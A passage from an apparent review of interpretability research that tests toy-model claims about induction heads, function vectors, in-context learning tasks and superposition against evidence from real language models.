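The evidence for the first claim is strong. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that when random text repeats, the best induction head in each of eight small open models directs between 0.87 and 0.98 of its attention to the right token, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Ablations also support the claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic sequences from context, and a model with 3 billion did only somewhat better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little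 difference.

These tests identify induction heads by their behavior, so they don't show that the heads depend on previous-token heads as they do in the toy model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested this dependence by removing eight or nine previous-token heads from three language models. Accuracy at continuing repeated sequences fell to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and to 0.3% in OLMoE, a larger relative of OLMo. But the models scored only 1 to 5% before the removal, and in OLMoE removing random heads caused most of the same drop. The Pythia result is the most convincing of the three, because accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero and removing random heads did no harm.

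The first claim is confirmed, at least for verbatim copying in models of up to about 8 billion parameters. There is less evidence for the wiring behind the copying, and GPT-2 shows that this wiring can vary.

### Do they explain in-context learning?

The main rivals to induction heads are function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact summary of the task. Suppose a prompt lists words with their opposites. To find function-vector heads, a researcher records each head's average output on such prompts, then shuffles the answers so that the examples no longer make sense. She inserts the average output of one head into the shuffled run and measures how much the probability of the correct answer rises:

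$$S_{FV}(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average output of head $a$ on intact prompts and $y$ is the correct answer. A high score means the head can convey which task to do even when the examples don't.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by function-vector score, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. But the two scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and vice versa, so removing the best induction heads also removes some of the function-vector mechanism.

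To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. In the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds mattered about equally, so a researcher who studied only that model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about larger ones.

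The ranking reversed on Olsson and colleagues' loss measure. In models larger than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the disagreement between the earlier and later work therefore comes from using one name for two behaviours.

Ablations that don't separate induction heads from function-vector heads still make induction heads look important for few-shot tasks. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) removed the top 2% of induction heads from models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters trained on ordinary text, and few-shot scores fell by 15 to 23%. Removing random heads lowered scores by about 4% at most. Some of the removed induction heads may well have carried function vectors too.

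Sabry and Belz also trained models with extra snippets in which a sequence of 20 random tokens appears twice in a row. In the two smaller models, this produced induction heads in earlier layers. But it did not consistently improve performance on few-shot tasks, and the models relied on their induction heads less than models trained on ordinary text did.

#### Copying words and copying meanings

Part of the fuzzy-matching idea has held up better. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and found both token and concept induction heads. Token induction heads attend to the next token they will copy, while concept induction heads attend to the end of the next multi-token word and copy its meaning.

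After token induction heads were removed, the models could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. Without these heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in an equivalent form. Removing concept heads made the models worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but left verbatim copying intact. The results for token heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

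Concept heads and function-vector heads do different jobs in translation. In one experiment, the first prompt called for translating a Spanish word into Italian, and the second a Japanese word into Chinese. Moving the concept heads' output from the first prompt into the second made the model translate the Spanish word into Chinese. Moving the function-vector heads' output instead made it translate the Japanese word into Italian. Few-shot translation therefore needs at least two pieces of information, the word and the task, and a token induction head supplies neither.

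#### Training a model without the copying signal

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that ablating induction heads in a finished model can show only that they are necessary at that checkpoint, not that their formation caused the ability to develop. Yin and Steinhardt found reasons to suspect that it might have. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism.

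Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the role of copying by changing how they trained a 1-billion-parameter model. Whenever a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair in the text, they left its second token out of the loss, so the model got no direct reward for copying it. This removed 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. To check whether the amount of missing data was responsible, they also tried leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens, which had almost no effect on copying early in training.

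They then gave both models 34 tasks in which the answer has to come from outside the prompt's examples, such as naming a country's capital. The altered model scored 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can turn up among the examples by chance. When the team prevented this, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. The altered model learned these tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model, without the sudden jump in the loss curve.

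This is strong evidence against the idea that few-shot learning needs the burst of induction-head formation. It doesn't rule out a weaker version of the stepping-stone conjecture, because the altered model still had induction heads, but fewer and weaker ones. The main comparison also used a single seed, though a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

When Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the loss measure using only tokens that copying can't predict, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared. So the jump Olsson and colleagues observed came mostly from the model learning to copy, which is the behavior their circuit explains.

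#### Grading the second claim

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on its architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard 36-layer model of 3 billion parameters with two alternatives. One started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers during training, and the other ran a block of eight layers twice. Removing induction heads hurt the two alternatives more than the standard model, both on few-shot tasks and in predicting later tokens. Most of the strong induction heads in the model that grew descended from heads that had formed while it was still shallow. Function-vector heads remained important in all three models.

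The second claim is partly confirmed for in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues measured it. Induction heads account for the early jump and still matter in finished models, but nobody in this line of work has shown that they supply most of the effect at scale. The claim is contradicted for few-shot learning, because Yin and Steinhardt found a different main mechanism through ablations in the larger models.

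A two-layer attention-only network is therefore a sound toy model of verbatim copying but a poor one of few-shot learning. It is less clear how small a network can be and still develop function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt found very low scores in the 70-million-parameter Pythia and suspected that it was too small, but scores were also low in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Rohweder and colleagues produced function vectors in toy transformers by training them on layered data, so the choice of task may matter more than the size of the network.

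## Choosing the task: in-context learning

A network that could learn several mechanisms learns whichever one its task rewards. Researchers have studied in-context learning with three main kinds of synthetic task: working out a numerical rule from examples, labelling pictures, and looking up something that appeared earlier. Each preserves a different part of what language models do with a prompt.

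| Task | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | A new rule in every prompt, which the network must infer from examples | Words, prior knowledge and ordinary next-token training |
| Picture labelling | The choice between using the prompt and relying on memory | Text, and any task other than matching |
| Associative recall | Looking up earlier pairs, often several times in one text | Rules, meanings and worked examples |

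### Linear regression in the prompt

To study learning from the prompt separately from recognising a familiar task, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer from scratch on prompts of this form:

$$x_1,\ f(x_1),\ x_2,\ f(x_2),\ \dots,\ x_k,\ f(x_k),\ x_{\text{query}}$$

Each $x$ is a list of 20 random numbers. The function multiplies them by 20 hidden weights and adds up the results, so $f(x) = w \cdot x$. Every prompt has new random weights $w$, and the network has to predict $f(x_{\text{query}})$ from the examples alone. During training it predicts the output after every input in the sequence, and the loss is the squared error.

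The network had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. Garg and colleagues compared it with least squares, the standard method, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Least squares recovers the hidden weights exactly from 20 examples. On a scale where always answering zero scores about 1, the network's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. It can't have reached this accuracy by recalling weights from training, because even the best match among the 32 million sets used in training would leave an error of about 0.2.

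### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Low error shows that the network learns from the prompt, but not how. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the network runs gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, on a small model held in its activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

Their construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax (the function that turns attention scores into shares adding up to 1). Each token holds a whole pair $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i = f(x_i)$. Suppose the small model starts with all its weights at zero and has the loss

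$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights to $w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The small model's prediction for the query is then

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

A linear attention head computes exactly this sum if it uses $x_i$ as the key, $x_{\text{query}}$ as the query and $y_i$ as the value. It takes the dot product of $x_{\text{query}}$ with each $x_i$, multiplies it by $y_i$, and adds up the results.

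Take the hidden rule $y = 2a + b$, two examples, a step size of 1 and the query (1, 2). The right answer is 4.

| Example | Answer $y_i$ | Match with the query | Answer × match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The products add up to 11, and dividing by the number of examples gives 5.5. One step of gradient descent produces the weights (2.5, 1.5), which give the same result: 2.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 5.5.

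A second layer can take a second step. The first layer has also replaced each example's answer with its remaining error, which is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 for the first example and 3 − 4 = −1 for the second. The second layer repeats the calculation on these errors and adds (−0.5 × 1 − 1 × 3) / 2 = −1.75. The prediction is now 3.75, much closer to 4, which least squares would get exactly.

### Does training find the construction?

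A transformer that could do gradient descent might still learn something else. To check, Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten numbers per input and ten examples. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size. The layer and the gradient step also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. After a simple rescaling, the team could average the trained weights with the hand-built ones without raising the loss. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gave a reason to expect this close match by proving that one gradient step is the best in-context learner a single layer of linear attention can implement.

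The match with gradient descent is looser in more realistic networks. Linear attention networks with two and five layers did better than plain gradient descent, so von Oswald and colleagues had to add a correction to it that transforms the inputs at each step. For five layers, they fitted ten numbers to get a good match, and the simple averaging test no longer worked. Restoring softmax and layer normalisation made the match worse again.

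The token format matters too. When $x_i$ and $y_i$ were separate tokens, as words are in a prompt, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two. It apparently used its first layer to join each input to its answer, much as the first layer of an induction circuit copies information between neighbouring tokens.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, found that depth changes which algorithm fits best. They compared networks with several textbook methods on prompts with fewer examples than unknown weights. Many sets of weights fit such a prompt perfectly, so the methods give different answers and the researcher can tell them apart. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which uses

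$$w = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Networks with eight or more layers matched least squares, the case $\lambda = 0$. When the team added noise to the answers, large networks behaved like ridge regression with the value of $\lambda$ that is optimal for that amount of noise.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes, small networks that predict a chosen quantity from the activations. In a 16-layer network, the probes could recover $X^{\top}y$ starting at about layer 7 and the least-squares weights starting at about layer 12. That order fits an algorithm that computes the weights from $X^{\top}y$. But several regression algorithms use both quantities, so the probe results don't show which one the network runs.

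Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, doubt that such networks do regression at all. They trained more than 30 small transformers on linear functions $f(x) = ax + b$. A 12-layer network had almost no error when the test functions resembled those in training. When they drew $a$ and $b$ from a distribution ten times as wide, the network's average squared error rose to 73.5, compared with 199.3 for always answering zero. Least squares would still make no error. The networks also had "boundary values" that their predictions never exceeded. Regression algorithms have no such limit, although a network could run one and still be unable to represent large outputs. The results rule out a general-purpose regression solver, but not an approximate one that works within the training range.

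### Do language models learn this way?

Full-scale language models can do regression from a prompt. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) gave pretrained models 50 examples written as text. In one task, where only one of three input numbers mattered, Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression and 5.32 for random forests. These results don't show what mechanism the models use.

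Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that we can infer little about language models from the toy results. They object to how the toy networks were trained and to the weights the construction needs.

A regression network trains on the same kind of problem it is tested on, always presented as input–answer pairs, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text and acquires in-context learning as a by-product. The two kinds of training may lead to different algorithms. This is the most serious objection because it applies to all regression tasks, whatever the network computes.

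The hand-built weights also look unlike those of real models. In the construction, the key and query matrices keep the $x$ part of each token and discard the rest:

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the width of LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed matrices would be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. But von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices have to match, so matrices with few zeros can implement the same algorithm. The construction also multiplies by $\eta/N$, so the weights would have to change with the number of examples. However, ordinary softmax attention already takes a weighted average, which could supply the division by $N$.

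#### Comparing prompts with fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues also tested LLaMA-7B. They gave it up to eight examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned it on the same examples by gradient descent and compared the outputs. The tasks were four standard text classification problems, such as assigning news stories to topics. In some runs they updated the whole model, and in others only the value matrix of one layer, where von Oswald and colleagues' account would place the small model.

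Prompting and fine-tuning behaved differently. Their ten most likely next tokens overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Its accuracy on news topics was 0.42 with eight examples and became comparable with prompting's only with 512, at 0.69.

Example order also helps distinguish in-context learning from gradient descent. A gradient step on a batch averages over the examples, so their order has no effect. The team put eight examples in ten different orders, and LLaMA-7B's predictions varied considerably. Sensitivity to order alone doesn't rule out gradient descent, because order also matters in the construction of Akyürek and colleagues, which takes one example at a time. But prompting was more sensitive to order than training with two common optimisers that update the weights repeatedly.

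Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023) had earlier seemed to connect gradient descent with real language models by reporting that adding examples to a prompt changes a model's activations in much the same direction as fine-tuning on them. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison in a 1.3-billion-parameter model and added a missing control, a network with random weights. On a set of film reviews, the trained model's similarity score was 0.05 and the untrained network's was 0.09, where 1 means identical directions. Since the untrained network can't learn in context, the score can't be evidence of how models do it. A second measure, based on attention scores, was higher for the trained model on some datasets but not on others.

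Part of the original similarity came from how the earlier work rescaled the activations. Deutch and colleagues showed that, after this rescaling, even two unrelated random changes of the right size would score 0.25.

Deutch and colleagues also identified a reason in-context learning and fine-tuning should differ. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use information only from the layers before it. In fine-tuning, the update to a layer also depends on the layers after it. When they tried a version of gradient descent that trains each layer separately, the average similarity of the activation changes rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still a weak match.

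These experiments contradict the strong claim that in-context learning in language models is equivalent to fine-tuning the model. The original claim about toy models is narrower and concerns a small model inside the activations. Shen and colleagues could test only a few places where such a model might be, and they acknowledge that an exhaustive search was infeasible. The narrower claim is untested in full-scale models. Researchers could test it directly by finding the small model's supposed weights while a language model does regression, changing them, and checking whether the prediction changes accordingly.

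Later work has mostly extended the analogy without running that test. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) considers prompts in which each example has a score, and shows that attention can favour high-scoring examples much as policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method, favours actions with high rewards. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. Attention correlated strongly with the scores in several language models, but many mechanisms that prefer good examples would produce that correlation.

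### Picture labelling with controlled statistics

The regression task can't show why in-context learning appears when nobody trains for it, because the task requires it. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) uses a task that a network can learn either by using the examples in its context or by memorizing labels in its weights. The data come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contains eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing for the network to label.

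Each character has the same label throughout training. The network can therefore memorise the labels in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning. Alternatively, it can find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label, which is in-context learning. Both give the right answer in many training sequences, so the experimenters need separate tests:

- For in-context learning, the sequence shows two characters that the network has never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Only the context reveals which is which.
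- For in-weights learning, the sequence shows familiar characters with their usual labels, but the character in question doesn't appear in the context. Only memory can supply the answer.

#### Which properties of the data matter

Chan and colleagues then varied the data one property at a time. In-context learning became stronger when sequences were bursty, meaning that the character in question appeared several times in the context. It also grew stronger as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when they rotated and flipped the drawings to make 12,800 characters. The network needed both burstiness and a large number of characters. Giving each character several possible labels also helped, as did using varied drawings of each character instead of a single image.

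Most of these changes make memorising harder. With more characters, each one appears less often, and with varied drawings, the network has to recognise characters from drawings it has never seen. Burstiness instead makes the context more useful. Text has both properties, since most words are rare, but a rare name that appears once in an article is likely to appear again.

In these first experiments the networks learned to use either the context or their memory, but never both well. Language models clearly do both. Chan and colleagues reproduced this by making some characters much more common than others, according to

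$$p(\text{character of rank } r) \propto r^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, all characters were equally common and the network relied on the context. With $\alpha$ around 1, it memorised the common characters and used the context for new ones. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow the curve for $\alpha$ around 1, although the best $\alpha$ may depend on the experiment's other settings. Recurrent networks of the same size didn't learn in context from any of the data, so the architecture matters too.

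Reddy (2023), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects in a minimal attention-only network and traced them to an induction head that forms abruptly. The task is limited as a model of in-context learning because finding a matching character and copying its label is close to verbatim copying, which isn't enough for few-shot tasks such as translation.

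Evidence from real text partly confirms the toy result about the role of rare items. In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) searched a language model's training data for the passages that most helped its few-shot performance. Those passages contained more rare tokens than random ones did, and further training on them improved the model's few-shot performance. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only word frequency would give, because the selected passages also differed from the rest in other ways.

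### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped most of their runs after 500,000 training steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps, and in-context learning disappeared. Accuracy on the in-context test rose and then declined, while in-weights learning slowly improved and the training loss kept falling.

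This was unexpected because every training sequence contained the character in question, so the network could have kept solving the task from the context. It switched to memory even though its accuracy on the training sequences was already perfect. A researcher would therefore have described a different mechanism depending on when they examined the network.

The fading occurred at every depth Singh and colleagues tried, and deeper networks showed no clear advantage. Using more characters slowed the decline, as did a moderately skewed distribution ($\alpha = 1$), which also delayed the peak. With $\alpha = 2$, in-context learning never appeared. To get closer to language, the team replaced the drawings with token vectors from LLaMA models, grouped into 3,200 classes of five tokens each. In-context learning faded even sooner, perhaps because this dataset was smaller. This experiment tests whether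 the effect depends on images, but it doesn't test whether the effect occurs in language models, because the networks were still small and trained on a labelling task.

A penalty on large weights reduced the fading and may have stopped it. Singh and colleagues described the effect as the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a general solution to a less general one. They proposed that the parts of the network responsible for the two kinds of learning compete. A follow-up paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), found that these parts also cooperate. The final strategy was a hybrid that still used the context and shared some parts with the in-context mechanism it replaced.

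#### Has anyone seen this in language models?

A narrow form of in-context learning does fade during language-model pretraining. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could use context to handle tokens they had never seen and therefore had no stored information about. This ability appeared early in pretraining and soon vanished.

Ordinary few-shot learning seems to last as training continues. Shen and colleagues followed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, through part of its training. Its few-shot accuracy on news topics hardly changed, although its weights kept changing. Fully trained language models still depend on induction heads and function-vector heads. Few-shot learning may last because text contains a vast number of rare items, and in the toy model, in-context learning faded more slowly when there were more items.

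The toy result is therefore partly confirmed. Models can shift from using context to relying on memory during pretraining, but the evidence so far concerns unfamiliar tokens and doesn't establish that competition between the same internal parts is responsible. Anyone using the picture task should treat training length as part of its design and test at several points in training, not only at the end.

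### Associative recall

Associative recall, in its current form, came from an analysis of the errors that real language models make, whereas the tasks so far began with an idea about in-context learning. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) examined why alternatives to attention that use less compute still predicted text less well. It mainly studied gated convolutions, which combine each position with earlier ones through filters that don't change with the text.

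They trained 17 language models on the same text. The gated convolutions were worse than the attention models by up to 2.1 points of perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Predictions that complete a pair of tokens already seen in the same passage, such as the surname after a first name, accounted for 82% of the gap. On these predictions, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated convolution with 1.4 billion.

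Researchers already had a synthetic test of recall, and gated convolutions could solve it perfectly. The test was too easy in a particular way. It presented a list of pairs and asked for one of them at the end, whereas ordinary text calls for many lookups at unpredictable places. Arora and colleagues designed a harder version, multi-query associative recall. A sequence might be

K 4 R 7 B 2 … R ? K ? B ?

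where the network has to fill in 7, 4 and 2. Attention can compare each letter with all earlier ones, so a network of fixed width can handle longer sequences. Gated convolutions need to become wider as the sequence grows. The new task therefore reproduces the difference between the architectures that the old one missed.

It also led Arora and colleagues to add a limited amount of attention to the convolutional models, at positions that depended on the input. The best of these hybrids closed 97.4% of the gap on real text.

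In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) chose between architectures using several such tasks, in which small networks had to recall, copy and compress sequences of tokens. They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Scores on the small tasks correlated with how well each architecture predicted text when the computing budget was divided optimally between model size and data. This makes the tasks useful for discarding weak designs before an expensive training run. But the correlation can't show that small and large models solve recall in the same way, and it may not hold for architectures unlike those tested.

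The experiments partly confirm that recall explains the gap between architectures. Recall accounts for most of the gap, and adding the missing operation had the predicted effect. The experiments identify what an architecture must be able to do, but finding the circuit that does it requires other work, such as that on induction heads.

### One synthetic corpus for several phenomena

Regression, labelling and recall tasks each isolate one ability. Rohweder and colleagues instead used their layered data to look for several features of language models at once: induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect (self-repair).

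Their argument starts with what a good prediction requires. Suppose a hidden variable $z$, comparable to the topic of a document, influences every segment $x_1, \dots, x_m$ of a sequence. If the segments are otherwise independent, the evidence about $z$ adds up:

$$\log p(z \mid x_{1:m}) = \log p(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i(z, x_i) - \log p(x_{1:m})$$

Here $e_i$ is the evidence from segment $i$. To predict well, the network must collect evidence from separate places and combine it into an estimate of $z$. Rohweder and colleagues connect induction heads with collecting the evidence and function vectors with the combined estimate. Several parts of the network may also estimate the same $z$, so when one disappears the others can take over. The proof of this last step requires further assumptions about training and about how the network reads out its estimate.

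In the small version of the experiment, each sequence had 128 tokens in 16 segments. The team rejected any dataset in which information from other segments barely helped, which is a sensible way to check that a task rewards the mechanism under study. Across ten pairs of networks, the layered data strengthened induction heads, function vectors and self-repair. The team found the self-repair effect by removing single heads. When it removed whole layers, the evidence for the effect was weak and not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

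The larger version used an artificial grammar. Documents consisted of sections, paragraphs and sentences, and each had its own set of common words. A network with 17 million parameters was trained on 10 billion tokens of this text. Induction heads formed abruptly after about 6,000 steps, and function vectors strengthened from about the same time. Self-repair was stronger than in OLMo-1B. In both models it appeared first in the deeper layers and later settled in the middle ones. The N-gram model had no induction heads, function vectors or self-repair, even though its data had a skewed word distribution. So the skew that Chan and colleagues found helpful isn't enough by itself to produce these mechanisms.

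The comparison with OLMo-1B covers induction heads and self-repair, but to save computation the team didn't measure function vectors. The comparison also can't show that layered structure produces these features in natural text. In the control data, distant context was useless by design, so a mechanism for using it couldn't have improved the network's predictions. Data with long-range repetition but no layers would be a better control. The explanation is partly confirmed. Two of the three features follow a similar course in a real language model, but the proposed cause is untested outside synthetic data.

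## Choosing the data: superposition

A language model has to distinguish more than 50,000 tokens and many abstract properties of text, using vectors of a few thousand numbers. In a space with $m$ dimensions, at most $m$ directions can be perpendicular to one another. A model with more than $m$ features has to drop some or let their directions overlap. The 2022 toy model of Elhage and colleagues shows when a small network drops features and when it lets them overlap. The network's only task is to return its input, so what it learns depends heavily on how the researcher generates the data.

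### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues imagined a large network with a separate neuron for every feature, and asked whether a smaller network could store that network's activations and recover them. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is off (zero) with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Elhage and colleagues describe this last choice as arbitrary. The toy network compresses the $n$ numbers into a smaller number $m$ and then expands them again:

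$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

The column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$. The network reads the features back with the same matrix, so it is always clear which direction belongs to which feature. The vector $b$ holds one bias per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

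$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importances reflect the fact that some features help a model's predictions more than others.

The trade-off is easiest to see when exactly one feature is on, with the value 1. Summed over the possible choices of that feature, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

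The left-hand sum is the error in the feature that is on, and it is small when the network represents that feature well. The right-hand sum is interference, meaning false signals in features that are off. If two vectors point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and ReLU removes the false signal, so it adds nothing to the loss. A slightly negative bias lets ReLU remove the false signal when the dot product is small and positive, too.

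Without ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and the best solution stores only the $m$ most important features. So the toy model can't show superposition unless its readout is nonlinear.

### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through the smallest case. Two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0). The network has to store both in a single number, and uses $h = f_1 - f_2$. It reads out $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

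| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $h$ | Readout | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | $(1-p)^2$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | $p(1-p)$ |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | $p(1-p)$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) | $p^2$ |

The readout fails only when both features are on, so the average squared error for each feature is $p^2$. The variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$. The share of the variance that the readout recovers is therefore

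$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$R^2$ approaches 1 as the features become rarer. It is 0.89 when each feature is on 10% of the time and 0.99 when each is on 1% of the time.

A linear readout can only multiply $h$ by a constant and add another constant. Its best possible $R^2$ is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$:

$$R^2_{\text{linear}} = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

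Half of the variation in $h$ comes from the other feature, and making the features rarer doesn't change that.

The network could instead store only $f_1$ and always output zero for $f_2$. Its total error would be $p$, compared with $2p^2$ for sharing, so sharing is better when $p$ is below 1/2. If the network outputs the mean of $f_2$ instead of zero, the threshold falls to 1/3.

This matters for anyone who uses linear probes, a common way to test whether a model represents something. A probe could score 0.5 on a feature that the next layer can read almost perfectly using its nonlinear function. The gap between linear and nonlinear readouts also remains in larger cases. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout needs a width that grows almost as $k^2$ to handle any combination of $k$ active features, while a method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations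 can work with a width roughly proportional to $k$.

### From dropped features to shared dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained the toy model on five features of different importance, with two dimensions to store them. When the features were always on, the model stored the two most important features in a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

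To find where these changes happen, they returned to the case of two features in one dimension and varied both sparsity and the importance of the second feature, from a tenth to ten times that of the first. They trained ten networks at each setting and discarded the worst. The second feature was either missing, stored in superposition or given the dimension to itself, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The boundaries are sharp because each arrangement has its own calculated loss curve, and the best arrangement changes where two curves cross.

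With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, more shapes appeared. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. A feature that is perpendicular to all others has $D_i = 1$. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular arrangement of vectors:

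| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many such shapes can coexist in one network without interfering, because each has its own dimensions. Within a shape, recovery depends on how many features are on. In a triangle, the vectors are 120 degrees apart, so one active feature adds −1/2 to the output for each of the others, and ReLU removes both negative values. But if all three are on with equal strength, their vectors add up to zero. The network's activations are the same as when nothing is on, so no readout could distinguish the two inputs.

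Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that some of it was specific to the toy model. It does depend on the set-up. When they made one of five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions and the rare feature disappeared. Shi and colleagues describe a related toy model that has a quadratic objective and tends to form one large shared block instead of the ReLU model's small shapes.

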